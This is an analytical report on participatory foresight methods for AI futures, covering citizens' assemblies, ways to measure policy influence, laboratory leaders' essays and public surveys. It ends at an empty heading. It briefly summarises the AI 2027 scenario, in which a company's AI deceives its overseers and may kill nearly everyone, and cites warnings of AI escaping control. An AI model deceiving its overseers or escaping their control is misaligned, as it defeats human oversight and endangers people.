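# Participatory foresight methods for widening who shapes advanced AI scenarios

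## The three methods and what counts as changing a decision

Participatory foresight brings members of the public into structured work on possible futures. Participants are residents, patients, students, or people chosen by lottery, rather than professional forecasters or developers of the technology under discussion. They help describe what could happen and judge what someone should do about it now. The idea is nearly as old as futures studies, which took shape in the 1960s around strategic planning and war games. Two early dissenters, Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert, complained in 1987 that "the man in the street has practically no say" in how the future is shaped, as Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen recount in *Public participation in futuring* (2024).

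*Our futures* (Ramos, Sweeney and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the British innovation foundation Nesta, lists technology companies first among those who dominate long-term thinking, ahead of academics, consultants and government foresight teams. The hope for advanced AI is that wider participation could offset the influence a small group of developers has over accounts of what is coming. This assumes that participation changes decisions and that those changes can be detected.

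### Foresight, scenarios and forecasts

Foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures to inform present choices, not to predict one outcome. Much of this work produces scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how a future could come about, with explicit assumptions and turning points.

A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome. An invented example is "There is a 40% chance that AI systems will do most office work by 2032." Comparing many such statements with what happens shows how good the forecaster is. A scenario describes a possible course of events without assigning a probability. For example, one might suppose that two countries cap the computing power used to train AI, a third refuses, and the cap collapses after an election. It has to be internally consistent and worth preparing for, but nobody has to find it likely.

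*The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) distinguishes forecasting from scenario work by the underlying model. Forecasting models assume a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. Scenario work allows for those changes. Both can produce several futures, since a forecaster can publish high, medium and low projections. In the usual scenario procedure, described in the same office's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), officials pick two large uncertainties and cross them. The guide's example crosses "the UK leads or follows in innovation" with "nations are open or closed", which gives four worlds in which to try out the same policy.

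This affects who can contribute. An expert is likely to be better than a bus driver at estimating the probability of a technical breakthrough, but has a much smaller advantage in judging which of four worlds would be tolerable to live in and what the description of each leaves out.

### Three ways of involving the public

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually several dozen or more, chosen by lot (sortition), normally with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Pfeffer and Newig, in *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, give roughly 80 to 160 as the usual size. Members hear evidence over several days, discuss it, and adopt recommendations. The assembly is the best-known kind of mini-public. Another is the Danish consensus conference, in which about 12 to 16 citizens question experts in public and write a joint report.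 An assembly's recommendations go to the commissioner, the body that ordered the process and usually paid for it, and are almost always advisory. Even the Canadian assemblies on electoral reform and the Irish constitutional assemblies could only recommend, as Jacquet and Van der Does point out in *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (2020).

In a participatory scenario workshop, people affected by an issue build scenarios, criticise scenarios drafted by others, or choose among them, often alongside experts and officials. Organisers rarely select participants by lottery. Of the 85 published participatory futures exercises that Barendregt and colleagues reviewed, 54 sought out specific groups, such as young people or local residents, and only 10 aimed at a representative sample. A workshop produces a set of scenarios, sometimes with a preferred one marked and a list of steps towards it.

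Design fiction starts from objects, documents or stories instead of arguments. Designers or artists make them as if they came from an imagined future, and other people handle or read them and react. Hawai'i 2060, an event on climate change that Ramos and colleagues describe, took a similar approach. Futures researchers turned four rooms of a Waikiki hotel into four versions of the year 2060. In one room, visitors listened to a chief executive who was negotiating to buy an island. In another, they sat on the floor and worked out how to feed the population of the largest island. Design fiction produces the artefacts and a record of what people said in response to them.

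Suppose a government is deciding whether to limit how fast AI systems gain abilities, and commissions all three methods. (The outputs here are invented.) The assembly might report that 71 of its 100 members want developers to obtain a licence before training any system above a set size, and give the majority's and minority's reasons. A minister can accept or reject that recommendation. The workshop might return four futures, based on whether the limit holds and whether other countries adopt it too, and note that in two of them public support collapses in the year a hospital abroad gets a diagnostic tool that domestic hospitals cannot use. The minister would learn what the decision depends on, but would not get a recommendation. The design fiction team might write a letter, dated 2033, in which a regulator tells a patient that the system able to read her scan is still awaiting approval. Some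 readers might be furious with the regulator and others relieved that somebody checked, and the government would learn which drawbacks of a limit people had not considered before reading the letter.

### Three reasons for asking the public

Barendregt and colleagues use the policy scholar Andy Stirling's distinction between three reasons for involving people in decisions. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect their lives. The substantive reason is that they know things experts do not, which improves the decision. The instrumental reason is that involvement makes a decision more legitimate and easier to carry out. All three apply to a limit on AI progress. People will live with the limit or its absence, a ward nurse knows what would be lost in practice if a tool were delayed, and a government could defend a limit more easily if citizens had helped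 to draw it up.

Organisers rely on the second and third more than the field's democratic language suggests. Barendregt and colleagues looked at why organisers chose particular groups and found that 15 of the 85 papers cited relevant non-expert knowledge and two cited a right to be involved. One project on future diets recruited "citizen-consumers" because they would have to adopt the new ways of eating.

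The reasons also set different standards of success, which causes much of the confusion about whether participation "works". A process meant to win acceptance can succeed completely without changing the decision, but one meant to improve the decision has to change it. The standard is less clear when the aim is to honour people's right to a say, but it is hard to see how a process could meet it if nobody with power considered what the participants said. Barendregt and colleagues found that participants commonly shaped visions and scenarios but had little or no say in whether anyone acted on them. They sorted the 85 exercises on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation", a classic scale of how much power organisers hand over. They placed 16 on the rungs where citizens hold real power and 44 on the rungs Arnstein called tokenism, and could not classify the other 25. They treat this sorting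 as only a general indication because it rests on their own interpretation of the published accounts.

### Congruence, consideration and structural change

Jacquet and Van der Does studied what researchers mean when they write that a mini-public had consequences. They found 1,455 English-language academic publications from before 2019 and identified three meanings in the 131 that dealt with effects on policy-making.

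*Congruence* is a match between a recommendation and a later decision, whatever caused the decision; 105 of the 131 publications looked for it. *Consideration* is evidence that decision-makers or public debate took up a recommendation, whatever they then decided; 128 publications discussed it. *Structural change* is a lasting change in how decisions are made, such as a new duty to consult; only 16 publications examined it. The counts overlap because most studies looked at more than one of the three. They measure what researchers chose to study, so they are not success rates. The 105, for example, include any publication that looked for a match and found none.

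The three do not always occur together. An Austrian consensus conference sent its recommendations to parliament, but neither parliament nor the press did anything with them. A citizens' panel on energy in Alberta got almost no press coverage, but the local council and its officials went through its report carefully when they discussed a new energy strategy. In France, experts and journalists argued about a consensus conference on genetically modified organisms, while policy-makers showed no sign of paying attention.

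Structural change can occur even when a process doesn't influence the decision itself. In Canada, six citizens' juries considered whether surgeons should transplant animal organs and tissue into people. According to Jacquet and Van der Does, no decision matched the juries' conclusions, and their recommendations were not considered in the decision process. But a decade later, two researchers interviewed the people involved and found that health officials had become more favourable to public deliberation and had developed standard procedures for including lay citizens. A study that stopped after a year would have recorded a failure. Few studies look for such later changes, probably in part because of the time and cost of waiting ten years.

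### Why a match is not enough

Congruence is the easiest of the three to check, since it takes only a list of recommendations and the policy documents. It is also the easiest to misread, as Jacquet and Van der Does show with an energy poll in Canada.

In November 2004 Nova Scotia Power, a private utility that supplied about 95% of the province and burned mostly coal, brought together 135 of its residential customers for a day and a half. They took part in a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample, give its members briefing papers and time with experts and each other, then survey them again. Guild, Lehr and Thomas (2004), in *Nova Scotia Power Customer Energy Forum Summary of Results*, report that 56% ranked wind first among the options for meeting demand, 27% ranked conservation first and 5% ranked natural gas first. 73% said the company should go beyond the legal limits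 on pollution even if bills rose.

Policy then moved toward what customers had favoured. In 2005 the company proposed spending another $5 million on conservation, in a press release headed "Nova Scotia Power Acts on Customer Advice". The regulator rejected the application, but by 2008 the company had a resource plan built around saving energy, and conservation programmes for its customers. Participedia's *Nova Scotia Power Customer Energy Forum* (2021), a student-written entry in an online library of participation cases, credits the poll with shaping that plan, but also reports finding no evidence that the results were used beyond the failed application.

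In *Democratic Illusion* (2015), the political scientist Genevieve Fuji Johnson examined how the decisions were made. As Jacquet and Van der Does read the book, later policy did reflect what the participants had asked for, but it came out of bargaining among politicians and organised interests, and the poll had very marginal influence. This is plausible because the provincial government had declared its support for wind power in 2001, the company had already tried to add some, and the organisers described the poll's setting as one of "increasingly strict emission requirements". The utility therefore had reasons to turn to wind and conservation even without a weekend of discussion among 135 customers.

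### The test for influence

Showing that a recommendation influenced a decision requires a record of what decision-makers planned beforehand, a documented route from the recommendation to the decision, and enough evidence to rule out other explanations.

*Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) shows why a prior record matters. In 2017 a panel of 40 Brussels residents produced 74 ideas for the region's ten-year transport plan. Vrydagh first counted simple matches and found 48 of the 74 in the first version of the plan, an uptake of 65%. Counting partial matches separately left 32 full ones. Vrydagh then compared the ideas with the coalition agreement and the minister's party programme from 2014. Of the 32 full matches, 20 repeated what the politicians already intended, five added something to it, and seven were new. Even seven may be too many, because the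 officials who drafted the plan could not remember learning any new ideas from the panel.

The same interviews showed that the panel's support gave the drafters, who were under attack from motorists and the press, the confidence to persist and an argument to use with politicians. One drafter called it "a godsend". Comparing texts could not have revealed this effect. The matches therefore overstated the panel's effect on the plan's content and missed its effect on the plan's political prospects.

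Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, turns this kind of checking into a procedure. For each proposal, the researcher asks whether the decision would have occurred, with the same content and at the same time, without the process. The researcher first checks whether the proposal went beyond existing policy, then whether policy later moved in its direction. If either answer is no, the search normally stops. If both are yes, the researcher asks people with inside knowledge what would have happened otherwise and what other influences favoured the same change.

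Not all evidence weighs the same, and Pfeffer borrows from Bayesian reasoning to rank it. Let H be the hypothesis that the proposal caused the decision, E a piece of evidence, and I everything the researcher already knows. The weight of E is the ratio

P(E | H, I) / P(E | not-H, I),

that is, how probable the evidence would be if the proposal had mattered, divided by how probable it would be if it had not. A minister's praise for an assembly has a ratio near one, since ministers praise assemblies they ignore. A change in policy after a new proposal is something influence requires, but plenty of other causes could produce it. Credible confirmation from an official who worked on the decision counts for much more, because it would be unlikely without real influence.

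For example, members of Berlin's 2022 climate assembly asked for an inner city free of carbon-emitting traffic by 2030. The city government had already agreed to that goal, so comparing their aims would have shown nothing new. But its plans had stayed vague, and after the assembly it set out more concrete steps and dates. One insider attributed the change to the assembly, and another thought this was plausible. Pfeffer counts this as partial influence because the government declined to commit to 2030.

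The procedure relies on insiders, who are few and may have reasons to flatter the process or keep quiet. It can also miss a proposal that endorsed an existing plan and so kept it from being dropped, which is why Pfeffer's interviews begin with the question of whether any proposal made a difference. And it covers only collective decisions, so a process scores zero if it brought a neglected problem to ministers who then decided nothing. Dantscher objects more broadly that much of the debate about mini-publics assumes a largely linear path from recommendation to policy. That is a fair objection and a good reason to record consideration and structural change separately, but it doesn't justify relaxing the standard for claiming that a particular decision changed.

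Scenario workshops and design fiction are harder to test, because they often recommend nothing that a later decision could match. The Government Office for Science concedes that proof after the event "will be hard", since the benefits of futures work often lie in new ideas or in bad ones that officials avoided. Evidence of influence then has to come from something smaller, such as an assumption that officials dropped or an option that first appeared in a workshop and later in a draft law. Claims of influence typically fall short of this, as Hawai'i 2060 shows. Ramos and colleagues write that a state law on climate change, Act 286 of 2012, came about "as a result of the event", and they point to its mention of future generations. This shows that the law came after the event and shared a theme with it. But the state's planning office had commissioned the scenarios as part of work on climate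 change that was already under way, so a climate law might well have followed without the event. To credit the event with the law, one would need to know what the bill's sponsors intended beforehand, and to hear from someone who helped write the bill what the event had changed.

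## Who writes the AI future now: evidence from texts and surveys

The claim that a few developers dominate accounts of the AI future is also about influence, so it needs the same sort of evidence as the claim that Hawai'i 2060 produced a climate law. Laboratory leaders certainly publish long and widely read descriptions of what is coming. It is harder to establish whether other people adopted those descriptions, and harder still to establish whether a government or an investor acted differently because of them.

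### How a prediction can help to bring itself about

A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared and institutionally supported picture of a desirable future that depends on some technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing how the United States and South Korea thought about nuclear power. In South Korea, the state made nuclear energy part of its story of national development. Barkett (2026) explains in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that such a picture carries a view of how people ought to live, and that the choices behind it become hard to see once institutions have settled on it.

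A chief executive's essay is not yet an imaginary in this sense, since nobody else has to share it. Barkett borrows the term "vanguard vision" for a future that the people closest to building a technology put forward with authority. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how such visions gather support. When someone with standing announces that a technology is coming, people who believe it act accordingly: investors put in money, engineers move into the field, and officials write a strategy or hold off on regulation. These actions make the technology more likely to arrive. Promises also bind the people who make them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites work by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach on a "lock-in" effect, in which investments must produce returns and promises must be kept.

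*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses OpenAI as an example. The company raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up although it had not achieved its stated goal of building a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. This fits the theory, but OpenAI also had a product with hundreds of millions of users, and some investors may have been paying for that.

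A forecaster's record is hard to judge when forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a technology has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 with ordinary funding and a 60% chance with an extra $100 billion. A prominent engineer announces that it will arrive by 2030, the money follows, and it arrives. The engineer now looks like a good forecaster, although the announcement made the technology more likely to arrive by attracting the money. Conversely, if a forecast of disaster prompts people to prevent it, the forecaster looks wrong even though the warning was useful.

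### What insiders treat as settled

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, in September 2024. He places very capable AI after the stone, farming and industrial ages, and sums up the research behind it in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that this phrase leaves out the companies and investors who chose to bet on it. The choice Altman leaves to society is mainly how much to spend on building up the supply of chips and energy, which his own company most needs. He warns that without enough of both, AI will be scarce and will serve mostly the rich.

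Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, followed in October 2024 with *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long as Altman's piece. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, curing most infectious diseases and doubling the human lifespan. He hedges more than Altman and lists things that could slow progress, such as how fast experiments can run in the physical world. He describes humanity as already tending toward liberal democracy, but thinks people will have to fight for it.

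Barkett finds the same rhetorical moves in both essays. Each author denies making prophecies but makes them anyway, presents AI's arrival as the direction of history, and admits to risks without changing his forecast. Neither discusses competitors, revenue or investors, so neither company comes across as a business with something to sell. The close reading is persuasive, and its best example is Amodei, who complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets and then predicts the end of most disease.

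Barkett's larger conclusion, that the position the two companies share pushes their leaders towards this story whatever their personalities, is weaker. Two essays from the same industry, written within weeks of each other, aren't enough to separate the effect of position from imitation or fashion, and Barkett concedes that imitation may explain part of the likeness. Barkett also acknowledges that the paper has no evidence that readers believed either essay.

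*AI 2027* (April 2025) came from outside the AI companies, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI only the year before. The month-by-month scenario, which he wrote with four others, follows a fictional American company that automates its own AI research and has superhuman systems by the end of 2027. It assumes rapid progress and a race with China. A small committee of company and government insiders finds signs that the company's best system is deceiving them and votes on whether to slow down. This is the one large decision the scenario leaves open. If the committee carries on, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and if it slows down, a very small group ends up with enormous power. The public protests and tells pollsters it disapproves, but has no part in the vote.

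This scenario also has the best-documented reader in government. US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The interview is evidence that he considered the scenario, but not that it changed a decision, and American officials were worrying about a race with China long before the scenario appeared.

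In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* turned from AI's benefits to its dangers, including AI systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons, and mass unemployment. He calls the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable". He considers the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. He acknowledges that AI might advance much more slowly than he expects. Pace is the main thing he treats as beyond our choice, and he leaves a good deal else open, including limited regulation, higher taxes on the winners, and whether businesses use AI to cut staff or to do more with the same people.

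Eight months later, Amodei put it back. On 12 September 2026 he published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei may have good reasons for the change. Over the preceding months he had become convinced that the risks required it, and he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

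The reversal complicates Barkett's account, in which futures with a different pace of development "simply do not appear" in the companies' story, because the companies themselves had now introduced one. But it supports Barkett on a different point, since the same few people who had told everyone that the pace was not a matter of choice were now telling them that it was.

The four companies agreed with one another and set the subject of the argument, but they could not immediately get the policy from the government they most needed to persuade. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to the AFP and Reuters report that The Times of Israel ran as *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) attributes his position to fear that China would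 gain an advantage.

### Who gets quoted and who gets heard

Counting the sources in news articles is a way to test whether one group dominates coverage without guessing at anyone's motives. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute analysed 760 articles on AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. This is good evidence that companies had an early advantage in the news. However, the study predates ChatGPT and covers every kind of AI company, so it doesn't show how much coverage the few frontier laboratories now get. Source counts also don't measure agreement, because journalists sometimes quote people in order to disagree with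 them.

Lawmakers hear from a wider range of people. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study in which Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act. Bakiner found several competing views of what AI is and how far law can or should steer it, and different groups framed their worries in distinct ways. Respondents also disagreed with lawmakers about what kind of legal oversight would work best. However, we cannot tell from the number of responses whose response changed the text.

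National strategies suggest that the language of inevitability also comes from governments. Bareis and Katzenbach examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, though their visions otherwise differed with each country's politics, culture and economy. Their study came out in 2022, two years before Altman and Amodei wrote their essays. Technology companies may well have influenced those documents too, but officials were already telling citizens that AI was inevitable, and they had their own reasons to, since they could use that claim to justify government leadership and public spending.

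The idea is older than any of the companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace it back to John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who argued in 1961 that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines a few years later, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, popularised it in 1993. Fiction still supplies some of the material. Amodei opens his essay on risk with a scene from the film *Contact*, and he worries that AI models trained on stories about rebellious machines could come to expect rebellion of themselves. If he is right, a story could help bring itself about without any investor or official believing it. (Some fiction has also reached governments directly, which is a matter for the evidence on design fiction.)

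Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three rival views of AI, and none of the texts they chose comes from a head of a frontier laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt or strictly control it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants growth without such restraints. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with marginalised communities, wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise all three camps for treating the future as fixed and so narrowing the choice of policies. Their own reading of the third text contradicts this, because they find that the Distributed AI Research Institute sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. The comparison shows that alternatives to the laboratories' accounts exist in public, but with only one text per camp it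 can't show how many people hold them.

### What the public expects and what it wants

Surveys can show whether people outside the industry have adopted its view of the future. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put similar questions to US adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap* (2026), a study published by Anthropic. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own work.

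*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, reports that the samples comprised 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, and that the two groups held similar views of what AI can do today. When the researchers ran the answers through Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. US growth has averaged roughly 2% a year this century, so even the public's answers imply growth at more than twice the usual rate. These figures depend as much on the company's model as on respondents' beliefs, but they make it hard to attribute the gap to the public expecting little change.

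Part of the difference comes from experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Employees of an AI company have work that suits the tools and know how to use them. They also have a stake in high expectations, and the staff who answered may not be typical of those who didn't. None of this shows that the staff are wrong about 2030. The two groups reason alike about the consequences of fast progress. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link very similar.

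*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC research centre ran on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten told the same pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and roughly half said the same of promoting innovation. According to Ortutay and Sanders, slightly fewer said it of competing with China, which was the president's reason for refusing a slowdown.

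The poll took place two weeks after the laboratory leaders' call, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found almost the same share, 63%, in February, when Amodei's latest statement on the subject was that slowing down was untenable. The two organisations asked slightly different questions, and Pew let people answer that they were not sure, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They are still close enough to show that most Americans did not get this opinion from the September essay.

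The evidence also doesn't show that the public persuaded the executives. Amodei's stated reason was that safety work needed time to catch up, and his essay appeared days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The public and the companies agreed, but the cause is unknown, as it is for the match between the views of Nova Scotia's electricity customers and the province's later energy plans. The dates do show that the companies' view got more attention than the public's. A majority of the country had thought AI was moving too fast for at least seven months before four companies said so, and Berkowitz wrote that the day they did might go down as the day AI changed.

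Public attitudes in the United States give little sign that the companies' optimism has spread. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 9% felt more excited, almost unchanged from a year earlier. Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes the gap between the public's fears and AI insiders' optimism as "night and day". If an imaginary has to be widely shared, the future in *Machines of Loving Grace* is not yet one, at least among the US public. Investors and officials are a smaller audience but may matter more.

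There is more agreement on the goals themselves. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, 48% named curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their three greatest hopes for AI, far more than named any other hope, according to The Decoder. Curing disease is also central to Amodei's 2024 essay. People may have picked up this hope from the companies, or the companies may have chosen to promise what everyone already wants, and a survey can't show which. The same respondents' greatest fear was job loss, at 64%.

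### Who knows and who decides

There is a reasonable case for letting developers lead, because they have used systems that nobody else has seen and they know how earlier predictions turned out. Amodei thinks people who don't build AI every day badly misjudge how often neat theories of its behaviour prove wrong. He is criticising those who consider catastrophe certain, and his experience should count for a lot on that subject. But he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree about it completely, which shows that technical people have no single account of the future to impose.

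But this expertise concerns what is likely, and it gives a developer no special standing to say how much risk is worth taking for a faster cure, or who should bear the losses when jobs disappear. The writers move between forecasts and value judgments without saying so. In the essay on risks, Amodei goes from forecasting enormous inequality to recommending progressive taxation, and tells billionaires that if they don't back a good version they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". The forecast draws on his knowledge of AI. The tax proposal may be sensible, but he makes it as one citizen among many, though with an unusually large audience.

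Most Americans seem to draw this line themselves. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15% of respondents in Anthropic's large poll trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Simple hostility to expertise therefore doesn't explain the low trust in companies, and Anthropic, as an AI company, had no obvious reason to want this result.

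The line is hard to draw in practice because developers control part of what they predict. Meteorologists can't change whether it rains, but when the head of a laboratory forecasts how capable AI will be in two years, the answer depends partly on how much the laboratory spends and how long it tests each model before release. Some of what sounds like a forecast is therefore a plan, which outsiders have a claim to question even if they know nothing about neural networks.

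Barkett raises a difficulty with having the public do that questioning. Deliberation about a trade-off assumes that people can know roughly what the trade-off is, and at the frontier even the developers are unsure what their systems will be able to do. This uncertainty is a problem for a citizens' panel that must choose between two options with stated downsides, but less of one for scenario work, which needs no probabilities. It also weakens the developers' own claim to decide, which rests on knowing what is coming.

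Anthropic now publishes its own scenarios through an online tool, *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. The tool breaks jobs such as nursing into tasks and sorts these into ones that AI leaves alone, helps with or takes over, along with new ones that it creates. Visitors enter how capable they expect AI to become and how widely they expect businesses to use it, and the company's model projects the resulting economy in 2030. A nurse can see what her predictions imply for growth and unemployment. She enters what she expects to happen to work like hers, which an engineer may know better than she does, but not which tasks she or her patients would want a machine to take over.

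## Case reports from citizens' assemblies on AI

The organisers of a citizens' assembly can ask questions that Anthropic's tool leaves out, such as which tasks people would want a machine to take over. In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, discussed this after learning that their county already used an AI tool to help its emergency operators. One resident said that when a call is urgent, "it feels like you'd want to trust a human mind".

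The table lists four such processes on AI and one on virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces that companies also call the metaverse. Taiwan's was closer to the deliberative poll in Nova Scotia than to a full assembly, because it lasted one afternoon and produced survey results. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran or commissioned the processes, but a reporter followed the Snohomish assembly, and two researchers attended both the Belgian and EU panels.

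| Case | Commissioner | Size | Question | Output | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, February–April 2023 | European Commission | 150 | What should guide "desirable and fair" virtual worlds? | 23 recommendations | Selective use in a Commission policy paper |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | 447, online | How should large platforms use AI to keep information reliable? | Survey results and a summary of opinions | Talks with AI companies; a partial match with a later anti-fraud law |
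| Belgium, February–April 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should come first in the next five years? | Nine key messages | Thanks from the prime minister |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university | 40 | What do citizens expect and propose on AI? | 20 proposals | None reported |
| Snohomish County, May–June 2026 | Civic Genius, a non-profit, with the county council's backing | 40 seats, 29 participants | How should the county government use AI? | 35 recommendations | A report to the council |

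### The mandate and the question

Whoever commissions an assembly can steer it before inviting anyone, by choosing the subject and wording the question. The European Commission asked the 150 citizens in its assembly what should guide the development of virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart (2026) point out in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that this question took for granted that Europe should develop them.

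The Belgian foreign ministry commissioned its panel as part of the country's 2024 presidency of the EU Council. The panel first met eleven weeks after negotiators agreed the EU's AI Act, so the largest European decision on AI was no longer open. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029. The Belgian presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), explains that they asked for views on how AI might develop rather than for recommendations, because technical advice could soon go out of date. This worry is sensible, but asking only for views also left the government with less that it had to accept or reject.

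Contractors can influence the mandate too. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run both panels, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as the topic.

*Cascade PBS reporting prompts "Civic Assembly" in Snohomish County* (Sanford, 2026) traces the idea for the Snohomish assembly partly to a news series on how local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT. Nate Nehring, a councilmember, read the series and sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly. The assembly's question covered only the county's own use of AI, which some members found too narrow. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), Jessica Rhodes, an elementary school employee, complained that facilitators kept cutting short discussion of the environmental impact of data centres. The director of Civic Genius answered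 that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

The Swiss participants had much more freedom to set their agenda. They sorted their concerns into eight clusters, then chose five to work on. But no public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none had committed to responding. A commissioner with power over a decision will usually want to limit the discussion to that decision, which may explain why the assembly with the most control over its agenda had less claim to a response than the others.

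### Who gets a seat

Organisers typically write to thousands of random addresses, then use quotas to draw members from those who volunteer. The quotas are necessary because some kinds of people volunteer much more readily than others.

Suppose an assembly has 40 seats and 400 people volunteer, 280 of them graduates, in a population that is 40% graduate. A plain lottery would seat about 28 graduates. Quotas would make the group match the population by giving graduates 16 seats and everyone else 24, but individual volunteers would then have unequal chances of a seat. A graduate's chance would be 16 in 280, or 5.7%, and any other volunteer's would be 24 in 120, or 20%.

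Quotas can't correct for whatever made people volunteer. The 120 non-graduates who came forward may care more about AI, or have freer weekends, than those who didn't reply. Small minorities can also be left out by chance. Even if 40 people were drawn at random from the whole population, there would be about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of it. Organisers can reserve a seat for such a group, but they then have to decide which groups deserve one.

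*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the EPFL AI Center in Switzerland, gives figures for each stage of recruitment. Of the 7,000 people contacted, 734 answered a questionnaire on AI, and 177 of those were willing to take part for four days. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and, after a weighted draw, 37.5% of the assembly. People who placed themselves firmly on the political right made up 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly, or three people.

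The organisers of Belgium's assembly sent out 16,200 letters and got 1,170 volunteers. They sent half the letters to less well-off people, because they volunteer less often, and reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25. They also wanted two members from the small German-speaking community and sent 200 extra letters there, but their final breakdown by language lists 35 Dutch speakers, 25 French speakers and no German speakers.

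Quotas can leave a group unrepresentative on characteristics they don't cover, as happened in Taiwan. The organisers texted 200,000 people and balanced the group by sex, age and region, but apparently not by education. The figures in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* imply that 88% of participants had a college education or more. About 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for roughly half. Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, has called the group statistically representative of Taiwan's population. It was representative by sex, age and region, but it included very few people with little schooling.

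A balanced draw can produce an unbalanced assembly if members don't turn up. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that Civic Genius sent 15,000 letters to fill 40 places. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a November 2026 discussion, still reports that 40 people deliberated, but KNKX, Sanford and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* all give 29. If 11 people stayed away or dropped out, the balance of the final group depends on who they were.

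### Briefing, speakers and small groups

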